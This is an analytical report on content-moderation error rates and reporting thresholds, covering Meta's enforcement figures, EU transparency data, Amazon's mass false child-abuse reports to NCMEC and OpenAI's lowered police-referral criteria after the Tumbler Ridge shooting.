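Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024, excluding those for large-scale spam, may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March, partly by raising thresholds and switching off systems that were wrong too often. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

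SMEX, a digital-rights organization, objects that Meta makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations. A platform that switched off all its filters would make no automated false alarms. Precision is a better test, and Meta first published a worldwide figure in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), with over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. The newest figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), are about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Compared with the 80% to 90% implied for December 2024, these figures suggest that precision has improved, but by less than the number of mistakes has fallen.

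If Meta still removes millions of posts a day, as it did in December 2024, a precision of 90% means that hundreds of thousands of those removals are wrong. Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. That percentage would be low under almost any policy, because nearly everything people post is harmless and never comes close to removal.

### Did Meta miss more?

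Meta's main measure of misses is prevalence, its estimate of the share of content views that go to posts breaking its rules. Meta reported little change in most areas, and the clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. The fourth-quarter figure for 2025 comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
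|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled, from 6 or 7 views per 10,000 to about 20. Meta had strong reason to play down the drawbacks of its new policy, so its admission that the policy contributed to the increase is credible. But the largest increase came when Meta also changed how it labelled the samples, and nobody outside the company can separate the two effects.

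The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) shows that the company was already adjusting its detection before Zuckerberg's announcement and that these adjustments had raised the prevalence of violent content on Instagram, so the baseline was not perfectly stable.

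Removals fell much more than prevalence rose. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports that, according to Meta's own figures, enforcement against content that nobody had yet reported fell by roughly half within months. Suppose 20 of every 100 such removals had been mistakes, the top of Meta's range, and Meta then made 50 fewer removals. Even if those 50 included all 20 mistakes, the other 30 would have been correct under the old rules. Meta may have removed some of these posts later, after a user reported them.

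Prevalence could stay flat despite this if few people saw the additional posts, or because Meta changed its rules. In the same announcement, Zuckerberg dropped restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, and a post that no longer breaks a rule can't count as a miss. The figure for hateful conduct could therefore stay stable even if users see more of what Meta used to remove.

In 2026 Meta reported that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in six months after it used large language models to find posts that its older systems missed. Overall precision stayed at about 91%. If precision for nudity also held steady, Meta was catching more of it without a larger share of mistakes, which usually takes a better classifier rather than a different threshold.

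### Abuse of members of Congress

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse, tried to measure Meta's misses from outside the company. It collected nearly 8 million comments on Facebook posts by members of Congress from the six months before and the six months after Meta's change, and used an AI classifier to find those that probably broke Meta's current rules. *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) gives the counts of these comments, and Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the total number of comments in each period.

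| | Before | After | Per 100,000 comments, before | Per 100,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | | |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 314 | 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

Headlines reported that threats against politicians had quadrupled, and the number of comments also grew two and a half times. Per comment, threats rose by about two thirds and hate speech by about 70%, while bullying didn't change. The total is what matters to the politicians who received the threats, but the per-comment rates are better evidence about Meta's threshold.

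Even the rates have other possible explanations. Meta had begun recommending political posts to more people, and a new president took office that same month. The study did not compare Facebook with a platform that had kept its old thresholds. If CCDH collected all the comments at the same time, Facebook also had more time to delete the older ones. The classifier's false alarms matter less for the comparison because they would inflate the figures for both periods.

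Meta replied that its own reports showed no increase in the prevalence of hateful conduct. Both findings could be right, since comments to members of Congress are a tiny and unusually hostile part of Facebook. Many of the report's examples disappeared from the site hours before it was published, which suggests that at least some were violations Meta had missed.

Other evidence is weaker. NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says* covers an earlier CCDH forecast of the additional harmful posts per year. 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy* reports that most of 7,000 users from groups that Meta's hate speech rules protect said they felt less safe. Their answers matter for judging the policy but can't show how many harmful posts Meta missed.

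### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Since July 2025 they have had to report accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct), precision and recall in a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first set of figures, which covers the second half of 2025.

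These figures contain a clue about how each platform tested itself. If A is accuracy, P is precision, R is recall and r is the share of harmful items in the test set, misses make up (1 − R)r of all items and false alarms make up rR(1 − P)/P. Together they must equal 1 − A, so

r = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the platforms' figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful items |
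|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

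Facebook's figures show that when harmful posts are rare, a classifier can miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy. If 1,000 of a million posts are harmful and the classifier misses 480 of them, it can still be right about more than 99.9% of all posts.

TikTok's figures imply that about 96% of the items it tested were harmful, which can't be true of ordinary uploads. It may have tested only videos that its systems had already flagged. Recall on such a set leaves out any harmful videos those systems missed, so TikTok's 94% recall does not show that it catches a larger share of harmful content than Facebook, which reported 52% but may have used a harder test.

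Snapchat's reported accuracy is too low to describe the same set of items as its precision and recall, which imply an accuracy of at least about 89%. One innocent explanation is that some of the figures are averages across countries. If so, the implied shares for other platforms would also be less exact.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% is hard to reconcile with its reliance on software. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first detected 95% of the removed videos. YouTube may now be counting only videos that software removed on its own, in which case every video a reviewer removed would count as a miss.

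Meta's precision figures differ between reports. In the EU template, automated moderation on Instagram had a precision of 97%, so 3% of removals were wrong. Meta's worldwide figure for all removals in the third quarter of 2025 was over 87%, so up to 13% may have been wrong. The two figures cover different decisions and places, and readers would get very different ideas of how often Instagram is wrong depending on which one they saw.

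The rules do not define what counts as an error. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform may base its accuracy figure on sampled re-review or on the share of decisions that users did not overturn on appeal. Under the second method, a platform would raise its reported accuracy by rejecting appeals. The template requires platforms to describe their method, but nothing requires them to commit to a target in advance, so the appeals record cannot show that they missed one.

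The EU also runs a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision and the reason for it. The eight platforms added 630 million records in the second half of 2025. The records leave out the posts themselves, so researchers can't check whether a removal was right. The records also don't match the platforms' reports. YouTube reported about 30 million removals of users' content under its own rules and without an outside notice, but it entered only 170,000 such removals in the database.

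The database does not make clear which decisions a machine made. X marked almost all its decisions as non-automated, although it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but labelled none of their entries fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already pointed out the same contradiction for all three platforms. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) adds that platforms often omit optional details that would make the entries more useful.

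### The 77% figure for Arabic

Large platforms must report accuracy figures for each official EU language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. The requirement does not extend to Arabic, which is not an official EU language. The best-known error rate for Arabic comes from a leak, and people still cite it as showing that Meta's algorithms wrongly flag Arabic posts as terrorism 77% of the time.

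The source is an internal Facebook review of moderation in the Middle East and North Africa, dated December 2020. Frances Haugen, a former employee, took it from the company along with other documents. Her lawyers gave redacted versions to the US Congress, and a group of news organizations began publishing stories in October 2021 (their coverage is listed in ISD's *The Facebook Papers*, 2021). WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* attributed the 77% to algorithms that detect terrorist content, while the Associated Press, in a story carried as MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), attributed it to human moderators. A Facebook spokesperson told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

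The figure most plausibly means that 77% of flagged posts were harmless, a precision of 23%. It can't mean that Facebook flagged 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, because little Arabic would have been left on the site. If 1% of posts were terrorist content, 99% of posts flagged by coin flip would be harmless, so WIRED's description of the result as worse than a coin flip is unfair. A precision of 23% might be acceptable for choosing which posts a reviewer should read, but it would be very poor for deleting posts automatically. The news reports don't make clear whether the flagged posts were sent to reviewers or deleted automatically.

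A second figure from the leak is easier to interpret. Facebook found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed, according to Arab News' *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). That is about the same as YouTube's rate in spring 2020. Neither rate is representative of all removals, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

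The internal review also treated false alarms as a business problem. Nearly half of the disabled advertiser accounts whose owners appealed had been closed by mistake, and the review warned that flagging too much content as terrorism might be hurting Facebook's prospects in a region where its revenue was growing fast. Wrongly closing an advertiser's account loses the platform a paying customer, whereas removing a post by mistake may cost it almost nothing.

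## Why were more than a million reports of child abuse images false?

In 2025 Amazon sent an American clearinghouse more than a million reports of suspected child abuse images, and 99.6% of them were false. Amazon had deliberately set a low threshold and reported the matches before anyone checked them. It had little reason to check under American law, because a company risks a fine for withholding a report but almost nothing for sending a false one.

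### What the law requires

The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes them to police around the world. The U.S. Code's *Reporting Requirements of Providers* requires an online company to report to NCMEC "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has actual knowledge of an apparent offence.

Until 2024 this duty covered sexual images of children. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, extended the duty to child sex trafficking and to online enticement, which means trying to draw a child into sexual activity. The act also raised the maximum fines.

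| | Before May 2024 | Now, under 100 million monthly users | Now, 100 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure to report | $150,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Later failures | $300,000 | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |

These fines apply only to a company that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report. The law doesn't require companies to look for abuse, so under this rule the government can't fine a company that doesn't scan, or one whose scanner misses an image.

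The statute doesn't specify whether a flagged image that nobody has looked at gives a company actual knowledge, and a cautious lawyer might assume that it does. The company could remove the doubt by having someone look at the image, but reporting it automatically costs less.

A company faces little legal risk for a wrong report. 18 U.S.C. § 2258B bars lawsuits and criminal charges against companies over their reporting, except in cases such as intentional misconduct, malice or recklessness. Companies may also decide what information to include in a report.

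### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scans images and videos from the public web before it trains AI models on them. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said it had detected 1,098,047 possible abuse images and videos in 2025. It removed all of them from its training data and reported them to NCMEC. When people at Amazon later reviewed the files, they confirmed 4,376. Amazon then retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

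The scanner used hash matching to compare each file with a database of known abuse material. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that this produced many false positives (carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*). Lowering a hash-matching threshold means accepting pictures that look less like a known image.

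NCMEC could not catch the mistakes because the reports contained neither the file nor its hash. Pfefferkorn says in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC learned about the false positives only in January 2026. Yet the volume alone was a warning, since the same part of Amazon had filed just 30,759 reports in 2024. Amazon also helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so the two had plenty of chances to talk.

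Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports Amazon's defence that it told NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not contain enough information to act on. Amazon used a separate channel so that they wouldn't dilute its other reports. This is compatible with NCMEC's account, because the warning Amazon describes was that the reports would be incomplete, not that nearly all of them would be wrong.

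According to NCMEC, police could not act on any of these reports, including the 4,376 correct ones. For police, a correct report was therefore as useless as a miss, although the correctly reported files were no longer in Amazon's training data. Amazon has since given NCMEC any web addresses it had for the confirmed files, so that NCMEC can try to get them taken down.

### What 250 false alarms for each find implies

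Amazon raised about 250 false alarms for each image or video it confirmed as abuse. Reporting the whole batch was better for Amazon than reporting none of it only if a miss was at least 250 times as bad for the company as a false alarm. Under the break-even formula, a ratio of 250 means reporting anything with more than a 0.4% chance of being abuse.

If Amazon really chose its threshold by expected cost, the cost ratio was probably well above 250, because that figure is an average over all the matches and the loosest ones were presumably wrong more often. In the million-item example, even a cost ratio of 1,000 led to only 57 false alarms for each harmful item caught.

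A ratio of 250 doesn't require a large expected penalty for a miss, because a false alarm cost Amazon so little. If an automatic report costs one cent, the expected penalty only has to be $2.50. An $850,000 fine would be enough if one in every 340,000 unreported images led to a fine. Damage to the company's reputation could easily add more. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* argues that companies over-report because the legal and reputational penalties for missing something are so severe.

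Still, probably no one at Amazon decided that one miss was as bad as 250 false alarms. A hash match gives the distance between two fingerprints, not a probability of harm. To choose a ratio, Amazon would have had to check how often matches at each distance were wrong. The only review it has described took place after it sent the reports.

The low base rate also explains much of the result. Amazon says in its annual account of this work that it scanned "billions" of items. If it scanned two billion, its false-alarm rate was about one in 1,800, which is very low for a classifier, but only about one item in 457,000 was confirmed abuse. If one item in 1,000 had been abuse, about 62% of the matches from a scanner with the same false-alarm rate and 90% recall would have been correct. A threshold that looked reasonable in a test on a small collection could therefore produce almost entirely false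 alarms on the open web.

Long hash lists make false matches more likely. NCMEC shares a list of more than 12.1 million hashes with companies that want it. Checking two billion files against that many hashes takes about 24 quadrillion comparisons, so one wrong match in every 22 billion comparisons would be enough to produce Amazon's false alarms.

A faulty pipeline is another possible explanation. Amazon says that filters it added in 2026 have substantially reduced the false-positive rate. If they did so without losing real finds, the old system had a worse trade-off between false alarms and missed images than it needed to, and some of the 250 false alarms for each find came from a poor tool rather than caution. A bad entry in the database could also cause many false matches. The hash of a blank picture, for example, would match blank pictures all over the web, however strict the threshold.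 Amazon has blamed the threshold and has not mentioned any such entry. Breaking down the false matches by distance and by the database entry they matched would show which explanation is right.

I think the most convincing explanation is that Amazon used one threshold for two different actions.

Removing a harmless picture from billions of training items does practically no harm, while leaving in a picture of a child's abuse could help a model produce more such pictures. So 250 false alarms for each find is easy to defend when the flagged pictures are only removed from the training data. A report takes up other people's time, so it needs a higher threshold or a check by a person.

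Amazon could have afforded to have people check the matches. At the wage and speed that Tonneau and colleagues assume, this would have cost 20 cents an item, or about $220,000 for the year. That is about $50 for each confirmed file, though specialists who review abuse images probably cost more. Amazon Photos, the company's picture storage service, already had people verify its matches, and it reported 21,437 images in 2025. By August 2026, Amazon was also having people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

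### The dispute over Meta's tips

Meta sent NCMEC nearly 11 million reports in 2025, more than half of the total. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC found "consistency and quality issues" with nearly 1.2 million Meta reports of enticement and trafficking, many of which the police could not pursue. NCMEC also complained of duplicates and of violent content unrelated to children.

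Investigators closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because the reports lacked the information needed to open a case (The Washington Times, 2026). These were not necessarily false alarms, since a report may involve a real child even if it doesn't give the police enough information to find anyone.

Meta's age classifier is a clearer source of false alarms. It estimates whether a user who claims to be an adult is really a child, and Meta may report a sexual conversation based on that estimate. If 2% of the self-declared adults in such conversations were children, and the classifier flagged 80% of the children and 5% of the real adults, it would flag 16 children and 49 adults among 1,000 of these users. About three in four reports would then concern conversations between adults.

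Meta (2026) told Grassley that it was disappointed by NCMEC's description of its work. It acknowledged police complaints that its reports had not explained well enough why it thought a user was a child, so investigators could not get a court's permission to request records. Meta now includes at least 30 messages in every text-based report and marks reports in which only the classifier suggests that the user is a child. The additional messages help the police recognize a mistake, but they also show the police more of an innocent adult's private conversation.

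Meta blamed the violent content on a fault in how it bundled files, which it says it has fixed. It also blamed a coding error at NCMEC, which sent less serious reports directly to the American task forces that investigate these crimes, although the two had agreed that those reports would not go there directly. Meta says that fixing this error cut the number of reports without abuse images that reached the task forces by about 45%. If so, many of these reports reached the task forces because of the coding error and not because of Meta's threshold.

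### Did the new law cause the rise?

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) shows reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms rising from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. Reports of enticement reached 1.4 million in 2025, about 2.6 times as many as the year before. NCMEC credits the REPORT Act with a rise in reporting, and Meta attributes part of the surge in its own enticement reports to the law.

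The law raised the fines and widened the duty at the same time, and either could have caused the rise. A wider duty produces more reports even if no company changes its threshold, because companies must now report cases they previously didn't have to. It may also produce a larger share of false alarms. Software can compare an abuse image with a list of known ones, but to recognize enticement it has to judge what a conversation means and how old the people in it are.

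The totals suggest that the wider duty mattered more than the higher fines. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, up from more than 20 million in 2024, a rise of at most about 1.3 million. Enticement, trafficking and Amazon's AI reports together rose by about 2 million, so all other reports, which mostly concern abuse images, must have fallen by roughly 700,000 or more. They fell even though the maximum fine for a first failure to report had at least quadrupled. If the higher fines had led companies in general to lower their thresholds, these reports should have risen.

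This comparison is rough. Meta groups copies of viral images into single reports, which lowers the count without changing what Meta detects. The new fines also applied for most of 2024, so part of their effect may have come before 2025.

### Who pays for the false alarms?

NCMEC and the police do most of the additional work. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 urgent reports during the year, about one in every 400 it received, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Staff have to find these among the rest. TikTok routinely sent content unrelated to child exploitation, including pictures of adults and of clothed children, and NCMEC said this caused major problems for its staff and the police.

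If police officers spent ten minutes on each of Meta's 1.2 million enticement and trafficking reports, the work would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 officers. Amazon's reports probably took less time each, because they contained so little to examine.

False reports may make children in danger wait longer for help. In Facebook's simulated review queues, about 3% more work made the average wait seven times as long, and a police unit already at capacity could face a similar problem. Nobody has published a count of the cases that false reports delayed, so the size of this harm is unknown.

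Amazon's reports identified no suspects, so they are unlikely to have led the police to an innocent person. But a mistaken report from a social network can identify a user and include their messages. The company must then preserve the material for a year, up from 90 days before the REPORT Act. The law also restricts what the police may disclose about a report, so someone they clear may never learn about it.

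The false reports misled the public too. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports marked as related to generative AI. Amazon sent 380,000 of them, and none of those concerned AI-generated images. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked both for images AI had made and for images found in training data. Pfefferkorn describes how newspapers and politicians took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

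### The case for a wide net

Missing a real case can be terrible for a child. NCMEC's enticement reports for 2025 include more than 800 in which an offender travelled to meet a child. NCMEC also knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after criminals threatened to publish sexual images of them unless they paid. It thinks the new trafficking figures give a more realistic picture of a crime that companies previously had no duty to report.

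At ten minutes each, 250 false reports would take an officer about 42 hours, or roughly a week of work. Most people would accept that if the next report led to a child who was still being abused, but it would be harder to justify for an old picture that the police had already seen thousands of times. Amazon looked only for known material, so its finds could help NCMEC get copies removed but were less likely to reveal a new victim. Removing copies still matters to the people in them. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC over 20 years.

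A company can set a low threshold for scanning and have people check the matches before it reports them. Companies other than Amazon sent far fewer reports of abuse images in AI training data, about 12,000 in 2025 by NCMEC's count. NCMEC officials said that other companies' AI-related reports included details the police could use. These companies may have scanned less data, though, and nobody knows how much they missed.

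There is also a good argument for protecting companies that make honest mistakes. Scanning is voluntary, but a company that finds abuse must report it. If users could sue over every wrong report, a company could avoid both the lawsuits and the duty to report by not scanning, much as early internet platforms could reduce their liability by not moderating.

Companies have changed their reporting since Grassley's inquiry began, although the law stayed the same. Meta now does more to ensure that the conduct it reports meets the legal standard. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire* says that Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, said it was changing its reporting threshold to send fewer reports that the police can't use. Yet NCMEC had also criticized Roblox for sending too few reports about groups that push children to harm themselves. Raising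 the threshold would reduce the unusable reports, but finding more of those groups without again producing many false alarms would take better detection.

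## How have lawsuits and public anger changed chatbots' thresholds?

OpenAI now reports some ChatGPT users to the police on less evidence than it required in mid-2025. This is the clearest case of a chatbot company lowering a threshold, though OpenAI says it began the change before a mass shooting drew attention to the old threshold. Most of its other changes since then are new rules, and it has published almost nothing about how often they affect the wrong people.

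### The account that OpenAI banned but did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged an account whose owner had described gun violence to ChatGPT. Human reviewers banned the account. Staff debated alerting the Canadian police but decided against it, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). More than seven months later the owner, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, lists the victims as her mother and brother, five students and an educational assistant.

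The classifier caught this account, and the mistake came at the next stage, when people decided that the evidence did not justify a call to the police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026), quotes OpenAI's standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account.

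O'Leary also described more flexible criteria. The risk must still be imminent and credible, but reviewers can now infer it even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a time. She wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would report the banned account if it found the account today, so the threshold is lower for the same evidence. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases, which may have improved reviewers' judgement, but OpenAI has published no figures to show this.

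OpenAI's public wording changed too. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, as quoted by the technology site Futurism. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says that OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm. The later version omits "may", "serious" and "physical", although this could just be looser drafting.

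### Did the shooting cause the change?

In a letter dated 26 February 2026, 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary says the work with outside experts took place "several months ago". If that is right, the shooting did not start the change, although it may have led OpenAI to go further. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer questions about exactly when the new criteria took effect.

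Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* notes that OpenAI was already facing coverage of violent incidents linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut, when it described its police referrals in August 2025. Earlier public anger may therefore have contributed to the new criteria, but nobody outside OpenAI can show that it did.

If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI had already banned an account that met them but had not reported it. The company apparently applied the criteria only to newly flagged accounts. It might have found this one by rechecking the accounts it had already banned for violence.

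The shooter opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI's system for spotting returning users missed it, a failure unrelated to the referral criteria. The company discovered the account only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of such users, which would require a better system, not just a lower threshold. She also promised to assess the thresholds of the automated violence detectors periodically, which does not commit the company to lowering them.

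### What a needless report costs

OpenAI has warned that reporting too much, or "overenforcement," can distress young people and their families and may raise privacy concerns, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The article also includes a warning that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what companies might send them, including messages from people with mental health problems.

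These harms are hard to avoid because so few users are planning attacks. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning a serious attack. A classifier that flags 90% of the planners and only one in 10,000 of the other users would find 450 planners and raise 50,000 false alarms. Less than 1% of its flags would be correct. The company therefore needs human reviewers to check the flags before anything goes to the police, and the reviewers' threshold determines how many of those 50,000 people the police visit.

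The best threshold for the reviewers also depends on how often the police can prevent an attack after a report. Suppose an attack does as much harm as 10,000 needless police visits. If a report always prevented the attack, the break-even probability would be 0.01%. If a report prevented only one attack in ten, the break-even probability would be 0.1%, because most reports about real attackers would achieve nothing.

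The decision of June 2025 looks easy now because everyone knows what the account's owner went on to do. Judging the old threshold fairly would require knowing how many other accounts OpenAI banned on similar evidence and how many of their owners hurt anyone. Reporting every such account would have been an obvious precaution if there were 20 of them, but the police could hardly have followed up 200,000.

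### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests. Without an earlier figure, readers can't tell whether the new criteria increased referrals.

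It does show that referrals are rare. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, OpenAI referred about one in every 2.5 million of them during the quarter.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt. Those dates put his arrest in June, so the referral was not one of the 200.

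The other link was to a report on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a summary of USA Today's reporting by the Chinese technology site IT之家, documents a case from the same county. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. Officers who visited the woman found that she had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation. OpenAI's report to the police was plainly not a false alarm, and the police had evidence besides the chats.

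In both cases the police received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian man's lawyer objects, with some reason, because a violent sentence can mean something different if the chatbot had just suggested writing fiction. Including more context, as Meta now does in its child-safety reports, could make OpenAI's reports more useful even if the threshold stayed the same.

Nobody has published a general police assessment of the quality of OpenAI's referrals. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular figures.

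### Lawsuits over a missed warning

By September 2026, victims, families and witnesses had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The plaintiffs argue that the company was negligent because it did not tell the police. British Columbia sued as well (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Its premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the later private suits, saying the company had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

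OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the private claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A dismissal on those grounds would not settle whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn.

All these suits concern a report that OpenAI did not make. Suppose the 37 claims cost the company $1 million each, and a needless report costs it $1,000 in staff time and lost customers. The company would then save money by reporting anyone with more than about a 1 in 37,000 chance of committing such an attack. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, so its actual threshold is probably far higher.

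One reason may be that users get angry about false alarms too. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned conversations and reported some to the police, Futurism described a furious reaction. People who fear being reported to the police over a bad joke may stop using the product or confiding in it. OpenAI could lose many customers over a few well-publicized wrong reports, unlike a platform that deletes a post by mistake.

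In February 2026 Eby called for Canada to set a national minimum threshold for reporting, because companies seemed to face no consequences for setting their own thresholds badly. Canadian privacy law did not require companies to report such behaviour. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, mentioned a bill to update that law, but gave no date or details. Geist argues for more transparency instead of mandatory police reporting. If a legal minimum penalised only missed reports, it would give companies the same incentive to over-report that American law gives companies that find child abuse images.

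### New limits on talk of violence

OpenAI's 30 October announcement also included several new limits on conversations. The announcement came five weeks after British Columbia's lawsuit, but the company did not say the lawsuit had prompted it.

Under a new rule, ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even if the information is available elsewhere. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". The company therefore doesn't have to distinguish historians from would-be attackers, but historians who need the withheld detail can't get it from ChatGPT.

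A second change does lower a threshold, though only for some users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes more conservative answers about information that could be misused, for users whose recent chats show warning signs of violence. The break-even rule supports this because the warning signs make harm more likely, so a less suspiciously worded request can reach the same probability of harm. OpenAI plans to apply these stricter limits to everyone it predicts is under 18, with or without warning signs, so they will also apply to any adult whom the age classifier mistakes for a child.

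ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. These consequences of a flag are new, and OpenAI has not published the score that triggers them or the share of chats it expects to end by mistake.

### What happens when OpenAI can't tell a user's age?

OpenAI announced its age classifier on 16 September 2025, after what 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* called a wave of stories and lawsuits about teenage suicides. Business Today's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will tighten ChatGPT safety rules for teens* (2025) reports that the US Senate was holding a hearing on the risks of AI companions at the same time. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots affect children. OpenAI began using the classifier on 20 January 2026, three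 weeks after California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect. The law requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI had a commercial reason, as well as lawsuits, to sort users by age. Its age classifier allows it to restrict minors more and adults less. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* explains that the classifier would let the company offer an adult mode. OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations in that mode, but postponed its launch indefinitely in March.

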